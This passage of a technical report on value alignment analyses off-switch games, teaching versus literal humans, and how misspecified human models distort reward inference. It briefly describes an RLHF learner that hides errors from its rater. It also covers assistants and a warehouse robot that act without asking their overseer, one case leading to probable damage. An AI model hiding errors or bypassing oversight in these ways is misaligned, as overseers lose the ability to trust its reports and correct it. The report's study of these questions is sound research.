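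In a simulated shopping game with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant should hide almost everything from a human who chooses nearly at random, in effect choosing for her. With a perfectly rational human, an assistant that had no private information did only harm by hiding products, but the more private information it had, the more it should hide.

All this interference benefits her because the assistant's model is assumed to be correct. A wrong model can make the same behaviour harmful. In the example with the two computers, suppose she recognises that both are ordinary machines, and picks the one labelled "graphics" because it has an Intel processor. The assistant is wrong about what she could see. It believes that the label fooled her, so it concludes that she wants graphics machines and books one for her next job.

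### An off switch when both sides know something

The guarantee in the basic off-switch game depends on the human knowing what the action is worth to her. In the main example of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, she knows only part of what determines that value. An assistant has written code to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

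| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The best assistant therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is rational, both players know the rules and the assistant's model is right.

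Giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it waits for only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Limited communication can also reduce waiting, although an assistant that can tell her everything it knows can always defer without lowering the payoff. These effects persist even if she infers nothing from the assistant's choice to wait.

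The assistant's model is misspecified if the designer keeps the original game's assumption that the human knows everything relevant. The assistant then always waits and expects an average payoff of 2, because it predicts that she will approve exactly the right programs. She actually gets an average of 1, whereas a correct model would have given her 1.75. In this example, the wrong model makes the assistant defer too much. Designers who want an assistant that always defers might accept that loss, particularly if they doubt that the payoffs capture everything she cares about.

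A correct model can also lead to much worse results. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket its supervisor can't see. Retrieving an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The supervisor puts the risk at 30 per cent, which makes the retrieval worth 49 to her, so she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot correctly predicts that she wouldn't intervene, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack is likely to fall into the aisle. If both understood a request as a warning, she would stop the robot.

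The robot could also be wrong about how she interprets a request. If it expects her to take the request as a warning and she doesn't, it loses 100 by asking, with no benefit, and the result is −940. If it expects her to ignore a warning she would have heeded, it stays silent and the result is −840, whereas asking would have limited the loss to 100.

### More trips and more ratings

The machine that watches the shopper and the standard RLHF learner both have goal errors, because neither more evidence of the usual kind nor better reasoning corrects them. With the shopper, every flashy pack multiplies the odds by 9 again. The RLHF learner hides errors even after unlimited comparisons, and in a discussion under a blog post also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agrees that giving it the exact apparent value of every log wouldn't help either. Better reasoning doesn't help because both learners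 already draw the right conclusions from what they assume, and a more capable system might find better ways to make a log look good.

Holding both packs in front of the shopper could help by providing a different kind of evidence. But a machine that is certain she always sees both packs treats this as just another trip. If she picks the cheap pack three times, those choices only cancel her three choices of the flashy one, and her next ordinary trip brings the odds back to 9 to 1 in favour of flashy packaging.

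The machine that allowed a 50 per cent chance of her overlooking the cheap pack does much better, and its mistake is an inference error. If she buys three flashy packs and then chooses the cheap one once when the two are side by side, the odds that she wants more peanuts for less money are about 5 to 1. If she goes on buying flashy packs at the supermarket, those odds eventually rise towards 9 to 1, because the machine assigns a higher probability to her not noticing the cheap one there.

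A designer has to consider in advance that the machine may assume the human has more options than she does, because her choices won't reveal this error if everything she picks is already on the machine's list. If the machine assumes too few options, she may eventually pick one that isn't on the list. Freedman and colleagues' advice to assume a large choice set therefore has a drawback, since it favours the errors that are harder to detect.

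The RLHF learner that knew exactly what the rater believed and still hid errors has a goal error by both checks, even though its designer modeled her correctly. More ratings wouldn't have changed its policy, and no amount of reasoning could have recovered a preference that her ratings didn't reveal. The assistant that runs legacy code without asking has no error to classify, because that policy serves the human best.

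## A wrong guess about whether the human is teaching

A designer who knows exactly what the human can choose and see still has to decide whether the human is just doing a task or choosing her actions partly to teach the machine. The same action can carry different information in the two cases.

A *literal* human pursues her goal as if she were working alone, like the expert demonstrator in inverse reinforcement learning. A *pedagogic*, or teaching, human also considers what the robot will conclude from her actions. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, while a *pragmatic* robot assumes she is teaching.

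*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) measured how much teaching helps when the robot's assumption about the human is correct. In a simulated cooking game with four possible recipes and a noise level of 0.2, a teaching human and a signal-reading robot made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal human and a literal robot. With a noise level of 1, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so teaching hardly helped when the human's choices were very random.

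### Two blocks left

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a smaller game, in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. The robot learns nothing from her first block, because she doesn't mind where the shape stands. It puts a second block on top of hers. Each then has one block left, and the human goes first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains 1 point for a correct block and loses 1 for a wrong one, so the last two blocks are worth 2, 0 or −2 in total.

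Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants A. A literal human who wants A puts her block at the side, because a block on top would be wrong. If she wants B, both positions are equally good, since working alone she would fill one and then the other. A perfectly rational literal human therefore chooses the side with probability 1 if she wants A and ½ if she wants B. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in A is

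b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the *inference ceiling*. Assuming she is more rational can't raise it, because she is already perfectly rational in the calculation. More generally, suppose k moves are best for the true goal, and all of them are among the m moves best for the rival goal. The ceiling is then mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If k equals m, the robot learns nothing from the move, as happened with the first block.

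After she puts a block at the side, the robot should do the same only if its belief in A is above one half. The ceiling on that belief reaches one half when the prior, b, is one third. If the prior is lower, the robot responds to a block at the side by putting its own on top, which completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants B and completes it with a block at the side. The robot therefore builds B whatever she does, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it incorrigible in the short term.

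### How a signal gets its meaning

The signal-reading robot instead assumes that the human knows a literal robot is watching and expects it to make occasional mistakes. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot has a noise level of 1. If she wants B and puts her block at the side, the literal robot is two thirds sure of B and puts its block on top about 66 per cent of the time. If she puts her block on top, the robot is certain of B and completes it 88 per cent of the time. Her expected payoff is 1.32 for the side and 1.76 for the top, so she chooses the top. If she wants A, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24, so she chooses the side.

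Each shape now corresponds to a different move. A robot that expects a perfectly rational teacher can treat a block at the side as proof that she wants A, however low its prior probability for A was, and complete A.

The payoff difference that gives the signal its meaning can be very small. If the imagined literal robot never made mistakes, someone who wanted B would get 2 from either move and would have no reason to prefer the top. With a noise level of 0.1 for that robot, the top is better by only about 0.0025. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's result assumes the limit in which the human is perfectly rational and acts on any advantage, however slight. A real person would need a larger advantage. Even with the imagined robot's noise level at 1, a signal-reading robot with a prior of 0.2 would build A only if it assumed the human's own noise level was below about 0.37.

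Their one-round theorem says when this reasoning solves the whole game, including any later rounds. It has two conditions:

- Every goal has at least one best move for the teaching human, and no move is best for two goals.
- Signalling costs nothing, meaning that after any of these moves the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal all along.

Under these conditions, a perfectly rational teaching human and a signal-reading robot play optimally, because her move reveals the goal, the pair then earns as much as a fully informed team, and no pair could earn more. Checking the conditions takes a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions, which is far less computation than planning over the robot's possible beliefs.

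The block game meets both conditions, since B needs a block on top anyway. Even a signal that looks wasteful may not hinder the task. In a cooking game analysed by Malik and colleagues, the human signals that she wants a sandwich by doing nothing for a turn. The sandwich needs three units of ingredients and the soup needs four. The pair has four turns over two rounds, so they can spare one only if she wants the sandwich.

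The theorem doesn't establish whether a real person would use the same signals. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives the example of a human who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching colours is the obvious code, but the opposite code works just as well if both sides use it. If only one side does, the robot brings the wrong object every time, even though the human is teaching and the robot knows it. The block game avoids this problem because a block on top can't be part of A.

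### What a wrong guess does at a prior of 0.2

The table below is this report's own calculation from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's payoffs. It assumes that b is 0.2, that one human in five actually wants A, and that everyone is perfectly rational. Success means finishing the shape the human wants.

| Robot | Human | Success if she wants A | Success if she wants B | Overall success | Average payoff |
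|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | teaching | 0% | 100% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Literal | simply building | 0% | 100% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Signal-reading | teaching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Signal-reading | simply building | 100% | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |

The literal robot always builds B, so it succeeds whenever she wants B. The signal-reading robot fails only in the last row. Someone who is simply building B puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot interprets this as a request for A. She wants B in 80 per cent of cases, so this mistake makes the robot fail in 40 per cent.

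A wrong guess therefore loses 20 percentage points in either direction. If half of all people teach, the two robots do equally well. In general, for priors below one third, the signal-reading robot is better on average if the share of people who teach is more than

(1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

That share is 14 per cent when b is 0.3, 78 per cent when b is 0.1 and 98 per cent when b is 0.01. A designer who expects A to be very rare should therefore be nearly certain that people are teaching before building a robot that relies on their teaching. When b is above one third, the choice of robot makes no difference in this game, because the literal robot also chooses the side when it sees a block there.

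### Which mistake is safer

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which of the two wrong guesses a designer should prefer. Their example is a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a human take the pavement. A literal human would do this half the time if the grass were allowed, so a robot that starts from even odds and assumes she is literal becomes two thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. A teaching human would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that it is forbidden, a certainty that is unjustified if she was literal.

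They prove a ranking that holds in every game where human and robot receive the same payoff:

1. teaching human, signal-reading robot
2. teaching human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, signal-reading robot

Each pair does at least as well as the next. The first does at least as well as the second because the signal-reading robot is by definition the best response to a teaching human. The second does at least as well as the third because a teaching human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The proof doesn't require the human to teach perfectly. In the block game, the four success rates are 100, 80, 80 and 60 per cent.

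The second and fourth pairs are the two mismatches, so wrongly assuming that the human teaches can't give a better result than wrongly assuming that she doesn't. However, these two pairs involve different humans, and a designer can choose only the robot. The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, 80 per cent against 60 in the block game, but which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach.

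Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on existing data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others were told that a learner would watch them and then act in another grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. Each robot had to infer from a demonstration which colours were safe.

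As the theorem predicts, the signal-reading robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the signal-reading robot. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is surprising, because the signal-reading robot used a cognitive science model with settings chosen to match this data. When simulated teachers followed the model exactly, the signal-reading robot did better than the literal robot, as expected.

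Part of the explanation is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the model expects. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the signal-reading robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That fall wasn't enough to put the signal-reading robot behind, so Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to those departures too.

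A more accurate model of people did not help the signal-reading robot. A model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's demonstrations far better than either model alone, yet the robot that used it inferred the safe colours no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show that a better predictor can even be worse for inference. Their example has two possible rewards and three kinds of behaviour, and only one kind leaves any doubt about the reward. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, because it predicts the unambiguous behaviour well. But it is worse at interpreting the ambiguous kind, so it gives the correct set of rewards a probability of 12.5 per cent, against 14.8 per cent for the poorer predictor.

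If the 70 per cent figure carried over to the block game, the signal-reading robot would succeed 88 per cent of the time at a prior of 0.2, compared with 80 per cent for the literal robot. At a prior of 0.1, the signal-reading robot would succeed 86.5 per cent of the time and the literal robot 90 per cent. The figure comes from people the experimenters paid to teach, so it may be too high for someone who is just building.

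### Whether people teach without being asked

Other evidence suggests that people teach to some extent without being told to. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people play a game in which one player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks into one room, and the other could help or pass. They looked at useful first moves, meaning those that brought the goal closer. In one position, moving a blue block into the target room fitted six of the 48 possible goals, while moving a green block that covered a blue one fitted twelve. Although nobody had told the players to teach, their useful first moves ruled out significantly more rival goals than useful moves picked at random.

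The human helpers in that game were cautious and passed on more than 40 per cent of their first turns. A robot that becomes certain after one move therefore draws conclusions much faster than the helpers people are used to.

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, described to them as a student that expected teaching and an observer that didn't. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The student did significantly better only with five recipes, although ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the task lasted only two rounds, which probably made teaching easier.

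In their simulations with four recipes, the human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumption about it. Averaged over four different robots, the pair made the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and 40 per cent if she was noisy. Three of the robots, including a literal one, had almost identical averages across the different humans. The fourth, which assumed a human who was both literal and noisy, was about ten percentage points worse. These results suggest that the choice of robot matters less than the block game suggests, at least when the robot starts with no strong prior about the recipe.

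### Does reading signals give her more influence?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a robot that reads the human's signals gives her more control over the outcome, even if its model of her is inaccurate. In *One Step to Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, Lazarski (2026) calls the resulting assistant "corrigible by design".

The table supports the claim about control. With the signal-reading robot, she can get either shape by choosing where to put her block. The literal robot cancels her choice by putting its block wherever hers isn't. It is less clear that the signal-reading robot is responding to her, since it puts its block at the side after either of her moves. A robot that had no model of her and always chose the side would give the same results.

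But control helps her only if she knows that she has it. Someone who is simply building B may choose the side without realising that the robot treats her choice as a decisive signal. With the signal-reading robot, her success rate is 50 per cent instead of 100. The rate for people who want A rises from 0 to 100 per cent, but four times as many people want B, so overall success falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The reply is right about what she could achieve, but it doesn't rebut Milli and Dragan's point about what happens when she isn't teaching.

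The argument is stronger if the two mistakes aren't equally bad. The payoffs make getting B when she wanted A as bad as the reverse. If getting B when she wanted A were more than twice as bad, the signal-reading robot would be better at a prior of 0.2 even if nobody taught. A designer might reasonably accept more mistakes about the usual request to make an unusual but important one possible.

### Building the same shape again

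Better reasoning wouldn't correct either robot, because both apply Bayes' rule exactly. More evidence affects the two robots differently. Suppose the human wants the same shape every time and the robot keeps its belief from one build to the next.

Each block at the side doubles the literal robot's odds in favour of A. With a prior of 0.2, the odds start at 1 to 4, are even after the second build, and reach 2 to 1 after her move in the third, when the robot first builds A. The ceiling applies only to a single move, so the literal robot's mistake is an inference error that further moves correct whether or not she is teaching, much as a few vetoes corrected the wrong prior in the off-switch game.

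The signal-reading robot can have a more persistent problem. If it assumes perfect signals, a block at the side in one build and a block on top in the next together rule out both shapes, and Bayes' rule cannot produce a posterior. If the designer instead allows for one mistaken signal in ten, each block at the side multiplies the odds of A by 9, and each block on top divides them by 9. Someone who is just building B chooses each position half the time, so the robot keeps switching between the two answers, like the kitchen machine with the person who liked tea and coffee equally. Here, though, the person wants B and the robot keeps returning to A, which is a goal error by both checks.

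A robot that allowed for both humans who are teaching and humans who are simply building could correct itself. If everyone is rational, only someone who is simply building B would put her block at the side in one build and on top in another, so the robot could identify her after seeing one of each. This may not be reliable outside the block game, because estimating how much each person was teaching didn't improve the inferences of Milli and Dragan's robot.

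The robot could also learn from results. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for repeated games that guarantee the pair, in the long run, at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general. The guarantee is lower than the 80 per cent that the literal robot gets in the block game, but it covers a much wider class of games.

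The human can also learn from watching the robot finish the wrong shape. She may start putting her block on top whenever she wants B, which makes the robot's assumption about her true. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers look for robots that are easier to teach, and that simpler robots may be better for this reason. But in the block game at a prior of 0.2, a human who learns to teach gains nothing on her first build with the literal robot, while she always gets the shape she wants with the signal-reading robot.

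## A far-sighted model of a short-sighted human

In the block game, the human can easily think ahead to the last block. In longer tasks, people often plan only a few steps ahead, and may go for a small reward nearby when a much larger one lies just beyond the steps they planned. A machine that assumes they planned further ahead will conclude that the larger reward is worth little to them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such a human, along with others who err in different systematic ways, to measure how much damage the wrong assumption does.

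### A near reward and a far one

The example is a five-by-five grid of ice with holes that carry a penalty of 10 and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4. One move in five slips sideways. A human who plans at most four steps ahead will move toward the nearer reward, because her planning doesn't reach the other one. A machine that models her as noisy but far-sighted would predict that route only if the nearer reward was not much smaller than the farther one.

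The size of the mistake is easier to calculate without the holes and the slipping. Suppose the near square is three steps away and worth 1, and the far square is eight steps away and worth 4. She plans five steps ahead, so she treats the far square as worth 0 when choosing. Her noise level is 1, which the machine knows, and she goes to the near square on 73 per cent of her trips.

The machine assumes that she took both squares into account. Under that assumption, she would choose the near square 4.7 per cent of the time if the far one were worth 4, and 73 per cent of the time if it were worth 0. A single trip to the near square therefore makes the odds that the far one is worth 0 rather than 4 about 15 times higher. If the machine started from even odds, it now assigns a probability of 94 per cent to the far square being worth 0.

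If the machine can consider any value from 0 to 4, it eventually settles on exactly 0, which predicts her choices perfectly. It has correctly worked out how much the far square counts in her planning, but not how much she would enjoy getting there. When she sends it to fetch one of the two rewards, it brings the near one, and she loses 3. (This takes for granted that her short horizon is a limit on her planning and not a preference for having things soon.)

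### The bias and the wrong assumption about it

Chan and colleagues used simulated humans because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check a machine's estimate of it. They started from the standard equation for planning, which adds the reward of the next step to the value of everything after it, and changed one part at a time. Changing how later rewards count produced three kinds of myopia. Other changes produced random mistakes, optimism, loss aversion, an exaggerated sense of control, and a habit of judging an experience by its best moment.

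They then generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The machine watched up to 30 steps at a time and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct reward function, so lower is better. A machine that ignored the human and gave all 64 equal probability would score ln 64, or 4.16.

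When the machine knew the type and strength of the bias, it often learned more from a biased human than from a perfectly rational one. With enough data, this was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except loss aversion. Biased behaviour can be more informative because it can vary more with the reward. In the ice grid, a rational human goes to a far reward of 4 whether the near one is worth 1 or nothing, so the machine can't tell from her route which it is. A human who plans five steps ahead takes the near reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing.

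The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The machine again modeled correctly how far ahead the driver planned. With a planning horizon of three steps, the driver sometimes went off the road to overtake, from which the machine could infer that she cared a lot about speed. It gained about half the information it needed to identify the reward. With a horizon of seven, it gained almost none, because the driver merged between the same two cars whatever the reward was.

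Assuming the wrong type of human was much worse. When the machine treated every biased human as far-sighted but noisy, the loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences between biases. In some cases, the machine would have done better to ignore the human and keep its prior. This can happen in the example with two squares. The machine starts with even odds and a log loss of 0.69. After one trip to the near square, its log loss rises to 2.80 because it gives the correct value a probability of only 6 per cent.

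The machine doesn't need to know exactly how short-sighted she is. If it assumes that she plans anywhere from three to seven steps ahead, it correctly infers nothing from her trips about a square eight steps away. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A machine that assumed the wrong kind of myopia, in which later rewards count for gradually less instead of being ignored past a fixed horizon, also did better.

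A designer who can't identify the type of bias could at least fit the noise level to data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that a noisy-rational model with a fitted noise level can approximate many systematic biases, and that underestimating the noise is particularly harmful. In the two-squares example, assuming a noise level of 10 reduces the factor by which a trip to the near square multiplies the odds from 15 to 1.2, but the odds still move in the wrong direction.

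### Two theorems about small errors

Five steps instead of eight or more is a large error in this grid. A designer who has studied people carefully might hope that their model is only slightly wrong, and would want to know how wrong the target could then be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers.

An arbitrarily small deviation from the assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward if the deviation is adversarial, meaning chosen to do the most harm. Suppose one option is worth 100 more to her than another, and the machine assumes a noise level of 1. Its model predicts that she will practically never choose the worse option, but she does so by mistake once in a million choices. The difference in value that best explains this error rate is only 13.8, so the machine underestimates the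 true difference by about 86, even though its model was wrong about only one choice in a million.

To state the good news, Hong and colleagues measure how wrong the model is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the same quantity that determines where the posterior settles when every hypothesis is false. Here D compares the real probabilities of her choices with those the model predicts for someone with her true reward, and it is zero if the two match.

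They also need a condition on the model, strong log-concavity. Take some behaviour and plot the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it against the reward parameter. If the model is log-concave, the curve never bends upwards, so it can't have two separate peaks. Strong log-concavity adds that it has no flat stretches either, because it bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose steepness is set by a number c. Under this condition,

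expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

At her true reward, the model fits her behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by an amount D. The machine picks the reward that fits best, but no reward can fit better than a perfect model, so the machine's choice improves on the true reward's fit by at most D. Because the curve bends so sharply, a reward at distance d from the best fit must fit worse by at least (c/2) × d². If d is the distance between the true reward and the machine's estimate, then (c/2) × d² ≤ D, which rearranges to the bound.

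Suppose the values of two options differ by w, where w lies between −2 and 2, and the assumed noise level is 1. The curve is flattest at the ends of that range, so c is about 0.105. If the divergence D is 0.01, the estimate of w can be wrong by at most 0.44. Reducing D by a factor of 100 would reduce this maximum error by a factor of 10, to 0.044.

The actual error may be smaller than the bound. Suppose w is 1, so the model predicts that she will choose the better option 73 per cent of the time, but she does so only 68 per cent of the time. The divergence is then 0.0064, and the bound on the error is 0.35. The machine estimates w as 0.75, so its actual error is 0.25.

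The bound is no help for the human with the two squares. If the far square can be worth anything from 0 to 4, c is about 0.045. Her choices are very different from those of a far-sighted person with the same reward, and D is 1.66. The bound on the error is then 8.6, more than twice the width of the range. The actual error is 4, the largest possible within that range.

Hong and colleagues also apply their result to myopia, where the guaranteed upper limit on the error shrinks as the assumed discounting approaches the human's own. They tested the theory in a gridworld, in Lunar Lander (a simple game about landing a spacecraft) and with data from ten people. The results supported the hopeful theorem, with more accurate human models generally leading to more accurate rewards. The human data are encouraging because nobody had chosen those people's mistakes to mislead the machine, but ten people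 are too few to show how common the bad cases are.

A single softmax choice can satisfy strong log-concavity, but planning can break it. Suppose an action leads to a later choice between a reward of θ and a reward of −θ. The human will pick whichever is positive, so the action is attractive if θ is 3 or −3 and pointless if θ is 0. Seeing her take the action therefore supports both 3 and −3, and the likelihood dips between them, which log-concavity rules out. In a 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

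### Which wrong models do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which mistakes in the human model leave the learned reward equivalent to the true one, rather than measuring the error. The weaker of their two standards for equivalence requires both rewards to make the same policies optimal. The stricter one requires both to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy turns out to be unavailable. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so their results concern what a machine would eventually conclude.

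The table shows what each model tolerates. In the maximum causal entropy model, which is related to softmax choice, the human maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly.

| Assumed human | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | none | none (the ranking is ambiguous even without a mistake) |
| Noisily rational (softmax) | any, if she might take every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong noise level only |
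| Maximum causal entropy | some, but with no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness only |

The middle row shows that a machine that assumes softmax choice will still learn what is best for a person despite many patterns of mistakes, provided that the best action in every situation is also her most frequent one. The human with the two squares fails this condition. She most often chooses the near square, which is worse for her, so her mistakes don't average out.

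None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less. In 2024, Skalse and Abate showed that even if the assumed discount factor is close to the real one, the learned reward isn't guaranteed to rank policies similarly to the true one. A year earlier, they had thought the rankings would presumably be similar.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

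*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in the opposite order, and at 0.5 the rankings are practically unrelated. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The same holds if the machine is slightly wrong about what the human's actions lead to.

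This happens because rewards can nearly cancel. Suppose the human can stay put and get nothing, or take a reward of −98.5 now and a reward of 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second option is worth −98.5 + 99 = 0.5, so it is better than staying put. With a discount factor of 0.98, it is worth −0.5, so it is worse. If she acts on 0.98 and the machine assumes 0.99, she stays put and the machine infers that the second option is bad for her, even though it is good at the discount factor the machine uses.

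With a cost of 1 and a gain of 2, the same mistake wouldn't change the choice, because the trade is worth 0.98 at one discount factor and 0.96 at the other. But however close the two discount factors are, a large enough cost and gain can make the trade worthwhile at one and not at the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these are worst cases. A designer who could exclude such rewards in advance might avoid the problem.

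They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number gives two functions that are very close by that measure but rank every pair of policies in opposite ways. They further object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and leave open whether strong log-concavity should hold in typical cases.

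### How much hope the bound gives

The two groups' results are compatible. Consider someone who can go straight to her destination or stop at a café on the way. If her discount factor is 0.99, adding 0.99 to the reward for reaching the café and subtracting 1 from the reward for leaving it does not change her behavior. The curve in Hong and colleagues' theorem is therefore flat in that direction, and strong log-concavity fails. Their bound can apply only if the designer's reward space leaves out such combinations, whereas Skalse and Abate's worst case depends on including them.

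A designer can make the target less sensitive to errors in the human model by choosing a smaller reward space, which contains fewer rewards that could be mistaken for one another if the model is slightly wrong. But a smaller space is also more likely to omit something the person cares about, like the noise of the cleaning robot. Skalse and Abate likewise warn that a restricted space must still contain the true reward.

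Hong and colleagues give no bound on how well the machine will do in a new environment, and a small error in the reward parameters doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose the machine estimates the value of some good as 0.75 per unit when the true value is 1. The error does no harm in a choice between one unit and nothing. But if the machine later has to choose between 100 units and something worth 80, it takes the 80 because it estimates that the 100 units are worth only 75. The human loses 20, although the error in the parameter hasn't changed.

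*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for new environments, assuming a person behaves exactly as someone with a slightly different reward would. The learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as that slightly different reward would, apart from the usual error from limited data, but no number of demonstrations removes the remaining bias. The result depends on the two rewards being close. They are far apart in the two-square example, where the far square is worth 4 to the human but their choices fit someone for whom it is worth 0.

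The hopeful reading seems right as a guide to research. Better human models should usually give better targets, and the experiments support this. The pessimistic reading is safer for a designer who wants a guarantee, particularly if the machine will act in places where it has never watched the person. Chan and colleagues' results suggest getting the type of mistake roughly right before refining its exact strength.

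Knowing how a person discounts the future may still not be enough to work out what is best for them. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, which means they will give up a lot to avoid a short delay now, but much less to avoid the same delay a year from now. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that behaviour alone generally can't identify the best policy for such people.

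### People who are still learning what they like

The human with the two squares makes the same mistake on every trip, but other mistakes fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries several genres of film before finding out that she likes thrillers best. A machine that assumes she already knows her own taste will misread her early choices. Hadfield-Menell had this situation in mind when he doubted that people know their own reward parameter from the start.

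How much the machine can learn depends on how she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward she loses by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The machine can then find her best option simply by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a machine that acts on this guess loses at most 1 more in total than she does.

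But the machine can't learn how she values the rest. One person who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else, while another may like every genre equally and have settled on thrillers by chance. Both have no regret and make identical choices. If the thrillers run out, the machine has no basis for choosing between a comedy and a documentary.

The machine can learn more from a person whose choices stay noisy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second learner chooses by the softmax rule, using her current estimate of how much she likes each option, and that estimate gradually becomes correct. The machine counts how often she has chosen each option and works out which values would produce those frequencies. If it knows her noise level and she has tried every option at least once, its average error shrinks as it observes more choices.

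For example, suppose that thrillers are worth 1 to her and comedies 0, but for her first 20 films she believes that she likes them equally. Her noise level is 1. The machine typically estimates the difference as 0 after those 20 films, about 0.78 after 100, and about 0.98 after 1,000. It wrongly assumes that she always knew her taste, but the 20 choices she made without knowing it make up a shrinking share of the record. By the evidence check, this is an inference error.

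The result is limited because it assumes softmax choice with a correct final estimate, which, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, is itself an idealised model of a person. Someone who stops trying new things too early may never find out what she likes. Her estimate would then stay wrong, and a longer record would only seem to confirm it.

### Watching her from somewhere else

More trips from the same place don't help the machine with the two squares, because a value of 0 already predicts those trips perfectly. Better reasoning doesn't help either, because the machine has reasoned correctly from a false assumption. By both checks, it has a goal error.

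Trips from a different starting point give the machine evidence against its assumption that she is always far-sighted. Suppose that half of her trips start within five steps of both squares. On those trips she can take both into account, and she goes to the far one 95 per cent of the time. If she were always far-sighted, no single value for the far square would explain both kinds of trip. A machine that can't give up that assumption reaches a compromise estimate of about 1.45. It fetches the far reward when the two are equally easy to reach, but it would not do so if fetching the far one carried an extra penalty of 0.5, even though the far one is worth 3 more to her.

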